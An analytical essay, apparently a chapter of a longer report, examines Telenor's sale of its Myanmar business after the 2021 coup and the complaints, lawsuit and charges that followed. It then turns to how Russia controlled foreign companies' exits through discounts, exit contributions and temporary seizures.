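SOMO proposed several less drastic measures. Telenor could have encrypted or anonymized the sensitive records before the handover. Failing that, it could have stayed in Myanmar without operating until enough years had passed to delete the old data legally.

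Encryption protects customers only if the new owner does not get the key. But without the key, the junta would have had an archive it could not read, and the staff would have been in much the same danger as if they had wiped it. Anonymising the records would have been safer for the staff but would have protected customers less. Even without a name, a phone that spends every night near the same tower and keeps calling the same three numbers is fairly easy to identify. Removing the locations and contacts as well would come close to deleting the records.

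Telenor might have kept the archive away from Shwe Byain Phyu by staying on as a dormant company. But it was already meeting every request while it owned the business, and the junta wanted a working network. The junta seems unlikely to have let a dormant foreign company keep the records for years, or to have let its managers go home in the meantime.

For the period after the coup, then, I find Telenor's case against deletion convincing.

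Telenor's position on the years before the coup is weaker. Data minimisation, one of the early precautions the Norwegian NCP suggested, means collecting and keeping only the data a company needs. If a system automatically deletes records after a set period, no employee has to delete them during a coup, and routine deletion under a civilian government would not have looked like sabotage. Telenor had been getting requests for customer data since 2014, so it knew the authorities wanted such data.

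How much Telenor could have deleted depends on the storage rule that the campaigners asked about. If the law required it to keep everything for several years, it could have deleted little, but if the law covered only some records or a shorter period, Telenor passed on more than it had to. Keeping less data would have been only a partial solution in either case, because the most recent records are the ones that reveal where someone is hiding. It would have done more to protect people whose contacts dated from before the coup, when they had less reason to be careful.

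The campaigners also tried to delay the handover. In December 2021 they asked whether they could rely on Telenor not to transfer user data while the complaint was open, even if the junta approved the sale. The NCP left the question to the mediators, but mediation did not start until June 2022, after the new owners had obtained the data.

### Warning the customers

Telenor could have warned customers without altering or deleting their records. SOMO argued that the company should have contacted every user about the risks after the sale, worked with digital rights groups to train those in most danger, and sought funding for support. Many activists did not know what Telenor had stored about them, so they could not judge how much danger they were in. SOMO added that Telenor had advertised its Norwegian ethics and respect for privacy, which gave customers a false sense of security.

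Telenor answered that it had told customers how to use the internet safely. It had the impression many people were switching to encrypted services such as Signal and WhatsApp, and to virtual private networks, which hide a user's internet traffic from the operator. The Norwegian NCP thought Telenor's advice was too general. Telenor's online safety programmes before the coup had mostly been about tolerance and hate speech. The NCP also knew of no help for the customers most at risk.

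Encrypted apps solve only part of the problem. If the woman in the example had used Signal, the operator's call log would not have shown B, C and D, but her phone would still have connected to the tower in the eastern suburb. Useful advice would have explained that an operator can locate a phone even when nobody can read the messages on it.

One of Telenor's efforts to help may have added to the risk. When the junta blocked mobile internet, Telenor offered subsidised packages of ordinary calls and text messages. These kept people in touch with their families, but ordinary calls and texts leave the operator with the fullest records.

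A text message to 18 million people about military surveillance would probably have put staff in danger, and the junta had banned public communication about its requests. But the NCP pointed out that confidential contact is usually still possible in a conflict. Telenor could have briefed a few trusted organisations, which could have passed the advice on without naming its source. People who knew what was in the archive could have moved house or alerted their contacts, even though their records would have stayed in it. Telenor's failure to try a confidential warning is harder to excuse than its decision not to delete the records.

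### The interception equipment

Lawful interception equipment lets the authorities listen to calls, read text messages and follow a phone's location in real time. It goes by that name whether or not its use is legitimate.

Telenor bought the equipment before Myanmar had introduced the legal safeguards, such as court orders, that Telenor had made a condition for activating it. According to the campaign group Justice For Myanmar (2025), Telenor bought it from the German company Utimaco in November 2017, and the Chinese firm Huawei facilitated the deal. The system reached Myanmar in February 2018. European Union sanctions on such equipment took effect that April, and Norway adopted them in July. Myanmar Now reports that Utimaco maintains it then ended all its work on projects in Myanmar and has provided no products or support since.

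The Norwegian NCP found that Telenor went on to install and test the system and make it "ready for use". Justice For Myanmar alleges that this work continued from 2018 to 2021 and that the equipment was connected to a state surveillance centre, which the army took over on the day of the coup.

Telenor insists that it never activated the system, but SOMO describes the technology as "active" when it changed hands. The NCP did not find that Telenor had intercepted anything, and noted that the software needed updates that sanctions prevented Telenor from getting. "Ready for use" therefore probably meant that the equipment was in place and had passed its tests, but not that officers could have started listening the same day.

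After the coup, Telenor refused to activate the interception equipment for as long as it stayed in Myanmar. This was the most important protection it gave its customers, but Telenor has acknowledged that it would probably have turned the equipment on if the junta had threatened its employees.

Like the records, the equipment went to the new owners as part of the company whose shares they bought. Mizzima reported that M1 passed it on to Shwe Byain Phyu along with the majority stake. Greig reported that Norwegian police are investigating whether the sale of the equipment broke sanctions. In its 2025 letter, Telenor explained why it could not delete the records but did not say whether it had considered dismantling the interception system. Removing hardware that the junta was demanding to use would probably have been about as dangerous as deleting the records. Deciding before 2018 not to have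 it on the premises would have been safer.

### Surveillance under ATOM

Much of what people say about surveillance on the network since the sale, when it became ATOM, is inference. The *Myanmar ICT Ecosystem Study* (2024), which Telenor funded as part of the mediation, treats it as known that the junta has requested historical data from mobile operators. It is more cautious about live interception. In a passage the Norwegian NCP quotes, it advises people to assume that the capability is likely active on at least the four mobile networks, including ATOM.

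That is sensible safety advice, since an activist should behave as if someone is listening even if the chance is only one in five, but it is not proof. *As Myanmar Junta Extends Control Over Telcos, Surveillance And Privacy Risks Increase*, published by the digital rights group Access Now in January 2022, before the sale, similarly called it a fair assumption that the other three operators had already activated interception, because Telenor had described continual pressure to do so.

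ATOM seems likely to have started interception at some point after the sale, but it is much less certain when it did and how well it worked. The junta had a standing order for every operator to activate interception, and Telenor argues that no operator could have gone on refusing. The new majority owner had less reason to refuse than Telenor, and the equipment was already installed. The main obstacle was the lack of software updates. Utimaco says it no longer supports anyone in Myanmar, so ATOM would have had to find updates elsewhere or replace the system.

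Telenor's published figures for Myanmar end with 2021, so they can't show whether officials requested stored records more often after the sale. Even a full count for ATOM could miss the greatest danger, which is that the owner lets officials search the archive freely, without making requests. Customers who feared this could switch to another operator, but their old records would stay with ATOM.

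## How Telenor's exit has been judged

Norwegian authorities have been dealing with complaints about Telenor's exit from Myanmar since July 2021, but no court has yet ruled on whether the company broke the law. The Norwegian NCP has criticised Telenor, former customers are suing it and the police have charged it. The lawsuit and one of the two criminal charges are about records that Telenor gave the junta while it still owned the network, and the other charge is about the interception equipment. Only the NCP has published findings on how Telenor chose and checked its buyer.

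### The complaint of July 2021

SOMO complained to the Norwegian NCP on 27 July 2021, less than three weeks after Telenor announced the sale to M1 Group. The 474 organisations it represented stayed anonymous because of the danger in Myanmar, though the NCP checked the list in confidence. The organisations alleged that Telenor had not properly assessed or reduced the danger to its customers, had not meaningfully consulted the people affected, and had disclosed too little about its assessments. The complaint was about the exit, but the records Telenor was giving the junta at the time became a much bigger part of the case in August 2025, when NRK published its findings.

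An NCP first decides whether a complaint deserves a closer look, a step the Norwegian NCP took in September 2021. An NCP then offers to help the two sides reach an agreement. If they fail, it examines the remaining issues and publishes a statement. It cannot order compensation or force anyone into mediation.

Both sides accepted the offer, and the NCP appointed two outside mediators. Mediation began only in June 2022, after the sale had closed, with three days of talks in Stockholm. The campaigners objected that the harm was already done. The NCP had repeatedly told Telenor that the matter was urgent, but given the security concerns, it found too little reason to conclude that the company had acted in bad faith. Still, the delay meant that the two sides could discuss only lessons and remedies.

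### What the two sides agreed

After Stockholm, Telenor and SOMO signed and published a memorandum of understanding. They agreed that every option for selling the business had carried severe risks for customers and for the 734 employees in Myanmar, and that the junta could use people's digital traces to target them, their families and their contacts. They still disagreed about how Telenor should have ranked the risks, what it should have disclosed and whom it could have consulted.

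Telenor promised to fund an independent study of digital risks in Myanmar, to give civil society groups specific information about the risks from the sale, and to check whether its former employees faced new risks. Both sides would also explore how to set up a "digital security relief mechanism", in effect a fund for people at risk because of their digital traces. They hoped to reach a full agreement by the end of October 2022.

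Telenor kept some of these promises. It paid for the study, which the experts delivered in April 2024, and it published the results of an internal review led by a Norwegian law firm. The briefings went less well. The campaigners complained that Telenor often gave them information only after publishing it on its website, while Telenor pointed to a closed session in November 2022 where its experts had answered their questions.

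The check on former employees broke down because they did not trust Telenor. The campaigners say former staff faced harassment and violence for having worked there. The former employees refused to speak to Telenor's internal auditor, who reported to the company's board, because they feared the auditor could not protect their identities. Telenor offered to let them use pseudonyms and meet in Thailand or over an encrypted connection. The campaigners offered anonymous written accounts instead, but they say Telenor insisted on interviews. A consultancy working with Telenor found no new risks to former staff, but that finding is weaker because the frightened employees did not feel able to talk.

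### The proposed $180 million fund

The fund was the main obstacle to a full agreement. Before the last round of mediation, planned for early May 2024, the campaigners presented a detailed proposal. The fund would pay for emergency grants, safer ways to communicate, access to virtual private networks and education about digital risks. A group of international and local organisations would run it. Telenor would contribute $180 million, or $10 for each of its 18 million former customers, about what a customer had originally paid for a SIM card and some credit.

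That is 3.6 times the $50 million Telenor received when the sale closed. The campaigners based the figure on what customers had paid, so it would have been the same if the junta had misused nobody's records. This approach has some precedent. The Norwegian NCP later quoted an Australian NCP statement, from a case about Cambodian families, that treated handing over revenue earned in breach of the OECD Guidelines as one possible remedy. Even so, Telenor would probably have found it harder to dismiss an estimate of the cost of protecting the people in most danger.

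Telenor replied that the proposal went beyond the memorandum and skipped steps that the study had recommended. It wanted the fund only to raise awareness of digital risks. The study found that the general public badly needed such awareness, but also that human rights defenders increasingly understood the risks and often couldn't afford the tools to protect themselves. An awareness campaign would do little for them, and even less for someone whose call records the junta already had.

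The study listed eleven questions for the two sides to consider, but did not design a fund. It warned that it would be difficult to get help to the right people without putting them in more danger. A list of grant recipients, for example, would be very useful to the junta.

The last mediation session never took place because, according to a summary by the Norwegian NCP, there was "too great distance between the parties". The case went back to the NCP in September 2024. The memorandum had committed the two sides only to explore a fund, so Telenor could reject a specific proposal and still say it was keeping its promise.

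### Staff safety and customer safety

The Norwegian NCP published its final statement on 11 December 2025, concluding that Telenor's human rights due diligence had not matched the severity and likelihood of the harm in Myanmar. Its criticisms included the lack of an exit plan, the missing contract terms and Telenor's failure to reassess the sale once a local majority owner was likely. Telenor most strongly disputed the finding about its staff.

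After the coup, Telenor put staff safety first among its priorities and did not include customer safety. The NCP agreed that protecting employees is a core part of a company's responsibility. But it held that systematically putting one group first went against the OECD Guidelines, under which companies should rank harms by severity and likelihood.

The difference matters when customers face much greater danger than staff. Suppose protecting a customer would create a slight risk that the army questions an employee, but doing nothing would almost certainly lead to the customer's arrest and torture. Telenor would do nothing if it always put staff first, but might act if it weighed the two dangers. Under either approach, it would comply if an officer threatened to shoot a technician.

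In a reply published the same day, Telenor said that an employer cannot give instructions that put employees' lives at direct risk. This is hard to dispute, but it answers only part of the criticism. The NCP also had in mind quieter measures, such as confidential talks with people at risk and practical help for them, and it did not say that Telenor should have ordered its staff to defy the army. The danger of defying an order explains why Telenor complied with requests, but not why it did so little else for the customers concerned.

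The NCP's finding has a weakness too. It did not identify any request that Telenor could safely have handled differently, and a confidential warning could have endangered staff if the junta had traced it. The NCP established that Telenor could not show it had weighed the risks to customers against the risks to staff in each case, but not what Telenor would have decided if it had weighed them.

Telenor also complained that the NCP had overlooked critical facts by leaving out confidential information. The NCP acknowledged that the undisclosed risk assessments might have changed some of its conclusions, but it would not rely on evidence that the campaigners could not see and answer.

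### The ruling on remedy

The Norwegian NCP placed the main responsibility for the abuses on the junta. It then considered whether Telenor should help repair the harm. The NCP thought that, in general, giving customer records to a junta that uses them against its opponents may count as contributing to harm. Telenor could have foreseen the misuse and did nothing that reduced the risk. In Telenor's favour, local law required it to comply, and the junta backed its requests with threats.

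The NCP saw no need to decide exactly how deeply Telenor was involved. It considered the promises in the memorandum proportionate to Telenor's contribution, and recommended that Telenor help design, set up and pay into the fund, possibly with other companies. This supported the campaigners' call for a fund, but the NCP did not name a sum and so did not endorse their figure of $180 million.

Telenor answered that it had met its key obligations under the memorandum and would continue to explore how to set up a fund, which is roughly what it had promised in 2022. The NCP is due to invite both sides to a follow-up meeting by 11 December 2026 and will publish another statement after the meeting. It puts pressure on the company mainly through publicity.

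The NCP has also been criticized. Røst (2026), in *Tidligere Telenortopp fikk prestisjeverv av UD*, reported that Norway's foreign minister had appointed Telenor's former human rights director to the NCP while the complaint was still open. Joseph Wilde-Ramsing of SOMO called the appointment absurd. A few days later Elgesem (2026), in *Et mysterium*, defended the NCP and argued that its critics relied on untrue claims. The appointment looks bad, but there is no obvious sign that it helped Telenor, since the main finding went against the company.

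### The customers' lawsuit

Only a court can order Telenor to pay compensation. In October 2025, two Myanmar organisations and Tha Zin, the widow of the singer and lawmaker Phyo Zeya Thaw, notified the company by formal letter that they intended to sue, according to SOMO's *Telenor faces legal action over human rights abuses in Myanmar*. Telenor denied responsibility and asked the NCP to postpone its statement until the courts had finished. The NCP refused because it was applying the OECD Guidelines, not the law.

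In April 2026, a Swedish non-profit, the Justice and Accountability Initiative, filed a class action against Telenor at the Asker and Bærum District Court, near Oslo. It is seeking 9,000 euros for every customer whose data went to the junta, as compensation for distress and other non-financial harm, according to SOMO's *Myanmar customers sue Telenor for sharing private data with military*. The claimants know of at least 1,253 affected phone numbers, which news reports usually give as 1,253 people. Hasselgård and Nordahl (2026), in *Telenor anker i Myanmar-saken. Hyklersk, mener saksøkerne*, put the total claim at 125 million Norwegian kroner, while Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken* put it at 130 million or more. The total will rise if the claimants identify more victims.

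The class action is against the parent company in Norway, but the Myanmar subsidiary handed over the records, so the claimants need to connect headquarters to the decisions. They say they have evidence that the Myanmar team referred several requests to a risk team in Norway, which recommended complying. They also say that headquarters received regular updates about other requests and apparently never intervened. They don't know whether any request went higher than the risk team. If the documents support these claims, Telenor will find it hard to present the disclosures as local decisions.

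The same case includes two individual claims for financial losses. One concerns Phyo Zeya Thaw, whose call logs the army requested on 31 October 2021. It arrested him on 18 November. The other claimant, the activist Aung Thu, was already in custody when the army requested his records in September 2021. The army had dropped a sedition case against him and was about to release him, but in October it arrested him again at the prison gate. He received a five-year sentence under terrorism laws.

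The timing fits the allegation that the records helped the army, but the allegation will be difficult to prove. Aung Thu never saw the evidence against him, and the army could have found Phyo Zeya Thaw in other ways. The class action seems to avoid much of this problem by seeking the same sum for everyone. A customer would apparently have to show that Telenor shared the data, not that the data led to an arrest.

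B.T.'s *Domstol åbner for søgsmål mod Telenor i sag om data til militærstyre* (2026) reported that the case covers everyone affected unless they opt out, so customers don't have to come forward to be included. This matters for people who are in hiding or in prison, or who don't know that the junta asked for their records.

The district court allowed the case to go ahead as a class action, a decision reported on 17 September 2026. It found that the claim met the conditions for a class action but did not decide whether Telenor was liable. Telenor appealed, arguing that there was no legal basis for a class action. The claimants' lawyer, Jan Magne Langseth, told Hasselgård and Nordahl that this did not fit well with the company's public image on human rights. No ruling on the appeal was known as of early December 2026.

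If the claim gets a full hearing, Telenor will argue that its employees risked prison, torture or the death penalty if they disobeyed. The court may then have to decide whether that danger was serious enough to excuse the disclosures the claimants complain of, a question the NCP left open.

### The criminal charges

Campaigners first went to the police before Telenor had completed the sale. Myanmar Now's *Norwegian civil society network reports Telenor Myanmar sale to police* describes a complaint by ForUM, a network of 50 Norwegian organisations, which asked police to investigate whether the planned sale violated the law on crimes against humanity. No charge over the choice of buyer has followed.

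Later complaints focused on sanctions. Norway's foreign ministry filed one, even though the Norwegian state is Telenor's majority owner. Justice For Myanmar (2025) and ICJ Norway, a lawyers' organisation, had filed another in December 2024, covering 2018 to 2022. The Police Security Service (PST) at first saw no reasonable basis for an investigation, but the national prosecuting authority sent the case back to it.

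On 15 September 2026 the police searched Telenor's headquarters and announced two charges against the company (Andersrød, *Myanmar-saken*, 2026). Kripos, the national criminal investigation service, suspects Telenor of complicity in crimes against humanity between the coup and the completion of the sale, because its subsidiary repeatedly gave the military regime customers' traffic records while the regime was committing widespread abuses against civilians. PST, the police security service, suspects the company of breaking sanctions law.

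In Norway, a "charge" (*siktelse*) makes a person or company a formal suspect in an investigation, but it does not mean that a trial will follow. A police search of a suspect's premises is enough to create that status, which brings rights such as access to a defence lawyer. Prosecutors later decide whether to drop the case or issue an indictment (*tiltale*), which would send it to trial. Prosecutors have not indicted Telenor.

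The police have charged only the company, and according to Telenor's *Investigation and charges in the Myanmar case*, no individuals are under investigation. Telenor promised to cooperate fully and pointed out that the police had investigated the case before.

To prove complicity, prosecutors would have to connect Telenor's disclosures to the junta's crimes, which is harder than showing that it disclosed the records. The threats to Telenor's staff will probably be central to its defence here too.

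On the sanctions charge, Teknisk Ukeblad's *Myanmar-saken* quotes the police as saying that the sale of the subsidiary included sanctioned surveillance equipment and that the foreign ministry had not authorised this. But the equipment had arrived in Myanmar before the sanctions took effect, and it stayed in place when M1 bought the shares, so the case may depend on whether selling a company counts as selling the equipment it owns. If it does, Telenor needed the ministry's permission, and the Norwegian government could have refused it. Threats against staff seem a less complete answer to this charge, because Telenor could have asked for permission in Oslo, though it might reply that the junta would not have waited for an answer.

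Neither investigation is likely to finish soon. In *Tror etterforskningen av Telenor Myanmar kan ta flere år* (Seglsten, 2026), the lawyer Line Gjerstad Tjelflaat, whose doctorate dealt partly with parent companies' liability for harm done by subsidiaries, says she thinks the Myanmar investigation could take years. Seglsten compares it with the case of the oil company Lundin, which was reported to the police in 2010 for complicity in war crimes. A verdict in that case was due only in 2026.

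Flamman's *Telenor lämnade Myanmar* reports that on 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice found that the Rohingya had suffered genocide. The ruling has drawn more attention to the Telenor case but does not decide any part of it, because it concerns the violence against the Rohingya since 2017, while Kripos is investigating what Telenor did with customer records after the 2021 coup. The article also says Telenor is accused of selling personal data to the regime after leaving Myanmar, but in its charges Kripos alleges that the company handed over records before it left, and does not mention payment.

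### The government's role as owner

The Norwegian state owns 53.97% of Telenor, but the NCP did not examine the government's conduct as an owner. On 16 December 2025, five days after the NCP's statement, a committee of the Norwegian parliament opened an inquiry into the exit and the junta's use of Telenor's data, Teknisk Ukeblad reported.

The committee wants to see what ministers and Telenor told each other, but the government has repeatedly refused to release the documents. In April 2026 the committee asked the Auditor General, who audits the government for parliament, to look into Telenor's Myanmar business. After the police announced the charges, Sylvi Listhaug, leader of the opposition Progress Party, again demanded full access. Digi.no's *Listhaug ber regjeringen svare etter Telenor-siktelse* quotes her as saying that parliament needs to know whether the government gave Telenor advice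 or recommendations.

The inquiry can embarrass ministers and could help explain the sale, though it cannot convict Telenor or award its customers compensation. If ministers knew in late 2021 that a company close to the army was likely to take over and raised no objection, they would share responsibility for the choice of buyer. The documents might equally show that ministers left the decision to Telenor's board, as governments often do with listed companies they partly own.

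### Which claims have legal force

The accusations against Telenor fall into three groups. The table shows where each stood in early December 2026.

| Conduct | Binding law | Non-binding standards |
|---|---|---|
| Giving customer records to the junta before the sale | Criminal charge of complicity, no indictment; class action allowed to proceed, but Telenor has appealed | The NCP criticised how Telenor weighed the risks and asked it to help with remedy |
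| Selling the interception equipment with the business | Criminal charge of breaching sanctions, no indictment | The NCP noted the transfer but made no separate finding on it |
| Choosing M1 and going ahead after Shwe Byain Phyu joined | No charge and no part of the class action | The NCP found the due diligence and the contract inadequate |

The two kinds of conduct that could lead to a legal penalty have little to do with whether the new owner was worse. Telenor would face the same accusations about the records even if it had later shut the network down or sold it to a company with an excellent human rights record. The sanctions charge could have arisen even if M1 had remained the sole owner, because it concerns the missing permission, not the buyer's ties to the army.

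The campaigners' original complaint, that Telenor left its customers with a dangerous buyer, rests for now on the OECD Guidelines alone. The class action covers people whose records Telenor gave to the junta, and Kripos's charge covers only the period up to the day the sale closed. Neither covers the millions of other customers whose records passed to the new owners, or anything the new owners did with those records.

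## How the Russian state controlled sales and seized companies

From 2022 the Russian government decided which departing owners could sell, to whom and for how much. It faced hundreds of these owners and set up a standing procedure for them, whereas Myanmar's generals handled Telenor's sale as a single case, turning down one buyer and privately approving another.

### Applying for permission

Since March 2022, owners from countries Russia calls "unfriendly" have generally needed approval from a government commission on foreign investment to sell a Russian company. A sub-commission decides most cases, but President Vladimir Putin decides those involving banks, energy companies and some others. The "unfriendly" list now covers 49 countries and territories, according to the law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*.

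Either the buyer or the seller can apply for permission, but the Russian buyer usually does, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *As Russia Again Tightens Exit Transaction Rules* (2024). A sale without permission is generally invalid under Russian law, which gives sellers a reason to prefer a buyer with connections in the ministries.

Officials rarely refuse a deal outright. According to Dechert, they put it on hold until the parties change the price, the buyer's obligations or, in some cases, the buyer. They have no deadline and do not publish individual decisions.

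The commission's effect on the price became public in one early deal. The Canadian company Kinross Gold wanted to sell its Russian assets to Highland Gold Mining for about $680 million. After the commission got involved, the price was $340 million, according to The Bell's *How foreigners are disposing of their Russian assets*. A price cut of at least half later became the general rule.

### Valuing the business

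Before applying, the parties need a report on the company's market value from a Russian appraiser on an approved list. An approved association of appraisers then has to verify the report, as the law firm Linklaters explained in *Leaving Russia* after the rules changed in October 2023. Appraisers have to value the company as a going concern and can't mark it down because the owner is in a hurry. This rule is meant to stop a low negotiated price from reducing the state's share, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Russian countermeasures* (2024).

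Officials can still change the appraiser's figure. Fabrichnaya and Marrow (2023) reported for Reuters that the commission was demanding extra discounts on some deals. One source said the commission sent deals back and said the valuation should be 20–30% lower. The finance ministry denied forcing prices down, but said a price could change if the commission found the valuation incorrect.

A lower valuation reduces what the seller can charge and usually what the state collects, so only the buyer clearly gains. Officials may have been favouring buyers, but some of the appraisals may have been too high, and the secrecy makes it hard to tell which reductions were justified.

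### What the buyer had to promise

The October 2023 rules set performance targets for the buyer or the company, including maintaining its technical capacity, main business and workforce, and honouring its existing contracts. A ministry or other authority would monitor them. The rules also restricted any option for the seller to buy the business back.

These conditions went further than anything Telenor is known to have asked of M1, and a departing owner worried about its employees might welcome them. But they were about keeping factories running. Linklaters' list includes no conditions on the buyer's human rights record or on sales to the army, so a buyer who supplied the war effort could meet every target on it.

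### The discount and the exit contribution

For most of 2022 the commission had no published pricing rules. On 30 December it announced that sellers would have to sell for at least 50% below market value. It also introduced the exit contribution, which was officially "voluntary" until it became compulsory in March 2023. The minimum contribution rose in October 2023 and again in October 2024, when the minimum discount also rose to 60%.

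In October 2024 the sub-commission also began requiring Putin's consent for any sale of assets worth more than 50 billion roubles, about $500 million at the time. Morgan Lewis pointed out that no law provided for this consent and no procedure existed for requesting it.

Sources disagree about what the contribution is a percentage of. At first it was 10% of the sale price, or 10% of the market value if the owner sold at a large discount, according to *Russian Finance Minister Siluanov confirms conditions for foreigners to exit Russian assets* (2024), a report by the Russian news agency Interfax. Since October 2023 it has been a percentage of the full market value, before any discount. But the Interfax report, which also covers the later increases, describes the current 35% as a share of the deal's value, and the Library of Congress' *Russia* (2024) calls it a share of the sale amount.

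The law firms that analysed the published decision all apply the 35% to the market value, and they are very probably right. The Library of Congress itself cites an estimate that sellers would keep no more than 5% of a company's value, which fits only the law firms' reading. If the contribution were 35% of the sale price, the seller would keep 26% of the company's value.

### Dividing up a business valued at 100

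The table applies the minimum discount and contribution to a business with a market value of 100.

| Rules from | Highest price | Contribution | Seller keeps, if the seller pays the contribution | Buyer's total cost, if the buyer pays it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 50 | 5 (10% of the price) | 45 | 55 |
| October 2023 | 50 | 15 (15% of market value) | 35 | 65 |
| October 2024 | 40 | 35 (35% of market value) | 5 | 75 |

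The October 2024 percentages still applied in 2026, according to Dechert's guide from that year. The state collects the 35% in instalments, with 25% due within a month of the sale, 5% within a year and 5% within two years.

The rules do not specify who pays the contribution, and Morgan Lewis found that the Russian buyer or the Russian company usually does. Headlines saying that foreign owners keep 5% of a company's value are based on the seller paying it. If the buyer pays, the seller could receive up to 40%, the highest permitted price. But a buyer who is willing to spend 60% in total will offer only 25% if they also have to pay the 35% contribution. Much of the cost can therefore fall on the seller even when the buyer makes the payment.

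If the business really is worth 100 to the buyer, a buyer who pays both the full price and the contribution gains 25 under the current rules, compared with 45 under the March 2023 rules. The increases since then gave the state another 30, with 20 coming from the buyer and 10 from the seller. If the seller pays the contribution instead, the buyer's gain rises from 50 to 60, and the seller loses 30 to the state and 10 to the buyer.

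The two charges also raise different moral problems, because the discount makes a Russian buyer richer while the contribution goes directly to a government at war. Raising the contribution made a sale more objectionable to an owner who was leaving to stop funding that government.

All these figures are guidelines. The sub-commission can ask for more, reduce the charges or drop them, and it can approve some transactions, such as certain transfers within a corporate group, without conditions. Nobody outside the government can calculate the average rate that sellers and buyers paid.

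### What the state collected

Russia received nearly 140 billion roubles, about $1.45 billion, in exit contributions from January to August 2024, according to the Russian news site RBC, as reported in The Moscow Times' *Russia Hikes ‘Exit Tax,’ Sales Discount for Foreign Companies* (2024).

That is more than the known sales seem to account for. Foreign companies sold 34 businesses for $1.89 billion in the first half of 2024. If a business sold for half its market value, a contribution of 15% of market value equaled 30% of the sale price, so these deals should have brought in less than $600 million. Some of the rest may have come from sales in July and August, or from sales in late 2023, since buyers had a month to pay. The government may also have charged some companies more than the minimum.

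Sales were already slowing when the government raised the rate. The 2023 total was 97 deals, worth $11.14 billion. Dechert cites unofficial statistics showing that applications fell sharply in 2024 and 2025, largely because so many foreign investors had already left. The higher rate may therefore have raised less money than one would expect from the increase from 15% to 35%.

### Temporary management

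The April 2023 decree let the state take over the assets of owners from "unfriendly" countries if those countries took or threatened similar action. Putin used it that month against the Russian power companies of Finland's Fortum and Germany's Uniper. Within days, former officials of the state oil company Rosneft were running both companies, according to Bloomberg's *Russia escalates war on seized western assets, transferring local Danone, Carlsberg units* (2023).

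The manager chosen by the state votes the foreign owner's shares but may not sell the assets, and only the president can end the arrangement. In *Временное управление иностранными активами в России* (2026), which quotes two Russian academics on the law, the Russian government's newspaper Российская газета stressed that this is not nationalisation.

A foreign owner may see little difference between losing control of a company and losing ownership of it. Danone stopped including its Russian dairy business in its group accounts in July 2023 because it had lost control of the management. But the owner kept the legal title, which still had some value. The manager could not sell the company, so an ordinary sale required the owner's signature. Both Danone and Carlsberg eventually signed, for much less than they thought their businesses had been worth.

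### Danone's dairies

Danone, a French food company, began disposing of its Russian dairy business in October 2022. Putin placed the business under temporary management on 16 July 2023, and Yakub Zakriev, Chechnya's 32-year-old agriculture minister, became its general director. Zakriev is a nephew of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov, who has repeatedly been accused of human rights abuses.

Two other men joined the board during this period. Mintimer Mingazov was the son of a former Russian senator, and Ruslan Alisultanov had been deputy mayor of the Chechen capital, Grozny. In September 2023 a new company called Vamin R appeared in the Russian register. Mingazov held 99% of it through another company, and Alisultanov held 1%.

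Danone's buyer was Vamin R. Interfax's *Danone obtains clearance to sell Russian assets* (2024) cites a report in the newspaper Vedomosti that Zakriev had also been interested. Putin ended temporary management on 13 March 2024, and Danone (2024) announced nine days later that it had the approvals it needed. It completed the sale in May.

The price was 17.7 billion roubles ($191.5 million), according to a letter obtained by the Financial Times. Of this, 7.7 billion was for the Russian business's debts, which left 10 billion for Danone's stake, less than two years' profit at the 2022 level. The price was a 56% discount according to the letter, which implies a market value of about 40 billion roubles. Experts cited in The Kyiv Independent's *Danone finalizes sale of assets and exits Russia* valued the assets at 60 to 80 billion, which would make the discount at least 70%. Danone recorded a total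 loss of 1.2 billion euros.

Mingazov kept control for less than seven months. In December 2024 Alisultanov, a director from the period of state management, became the sole owner, according to The Moscow Times' *Ex-Chechen Official Takes Over Danone’s Russian Unit* (2024). Danone may not have known that this second transfer was coming, but Alisultanov's 1% stake had been in the register since before Danone agreed to sell.

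### Carlsberg's Baltika brewery

The Danish brewer Carlsberg announced in March 2022 that it would leave Russia. At the end of June 2023 it signed a contract to sell Baltika, the country's second-largest brewer, to a buyer it did not name. Putin put Baltika under temporary management on 16 July, the same day as Danone's business, and the sale fell through.

The new head was Taimuraz Bolloyev, who had run Baltika until 2004. He had campaigned for Putin in two presidential elections and sat with him on the board of a judo club. Vedomosti reported that Bolloyev's clothing company had become the Russian army's sole supplier in 2012.

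Carlsberg called the takeover illegal and wrote off nearly $1 billion. In October 2023 it cancelled Baltika's licences to brew Carlsberg's brands. Baltika sued, and a Russian court ruled the cancellation invalid that December. Bolloyev suggested nationalising the brewery, but the finance minister, Anton Siluanov, said the government had no such plans.

On 2 December 2024 Putin ended the temporary management of Baltika, and Carlsberg announced its sale to local managers. Carlsberg described the buyers as two long-standing Baltika employees who would hold equal shares and become general manager and deputy general manager. The managers the state had installed would leave.

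The purchase went through VG Invest, a company set up that August. Its director was Yegor Guselnikov, a vice-president of Baltika, according to Interfax's *Carlsberg selling Baltika to senior management* (2024). Guselnikov is presumably one of the two owners. Vinetur's *Carlsberg Surrenders Control of Baltika Brewing* noted that the public register does not show who owns VG Invest. This makes the second owner harder to identify, and outsiders would have difficulty checking whether anyone else is backing the two managers.

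The commission approved a price of 34 billion roubles, about $320 million. Carlsberg later reported receiving roughly that amount, according to Interfax's *Denmark's Carlsberg receives around $320 mln in deal to sell Baltika* (2025), so the exit contribution does not seem to have come out of its proceeds. Carlsberg also kept its businesses in Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan, which Baltika had partly or wholly owned. The two sides dropped their lawsuits.

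Carlsberg got a better result than Danone, at least in its choice of successor, and its brands may have helped. The Russian court had protected Baltika's use of them inside Russia, but the dispute was a nuisance for any future owner, and Carlsberg could offer to end it. Danone had something to offer too, and agreed to support its former business until July 2025 while the new owners arranged local supplies of some ingredients. Neither company has explained its negotiations in enough detail to show why their results differed.

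### Seizures in 2025 and 2026

Danone and Carlsberg had both been trying to leave. More recently, the state has also taken over companies long established in Russia. In January 2026 it put local managers in charge of the Russian businesses of Rockwool, a Danish insulation maker, and CanPack, a Polish-American maker of drinks cans, according to KSE Institute's *80 companies left the Russian market in 2025* (2026).

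On 13 July 2026 Putin also placed three Russian subsidiaries of the Dutch paint maker AkzoNobel under temporary management. AiF's *Путин передал активы производителя красок Pinotex во временное управление* (2026) reported that control went to a company already running Rockwool's business. AkzoNobel told shareholders that its ownership had not changed (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Putin decree puts AkzoNobel’s Russian arm under state control*).

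*Активы с местным колоритом* (2026), in the business daily Kommersant, reports that the paint plants hold 35% of the Russian market for powder coatings and that their new manager wants to restore contracts with state companies and the defence industry. This is unusually direct evidence that a successor intends to use a business in a way the foreign owner apparently did not. But it is still only a plan, and the word "restore" suggests that the plants had worked for such customers before.

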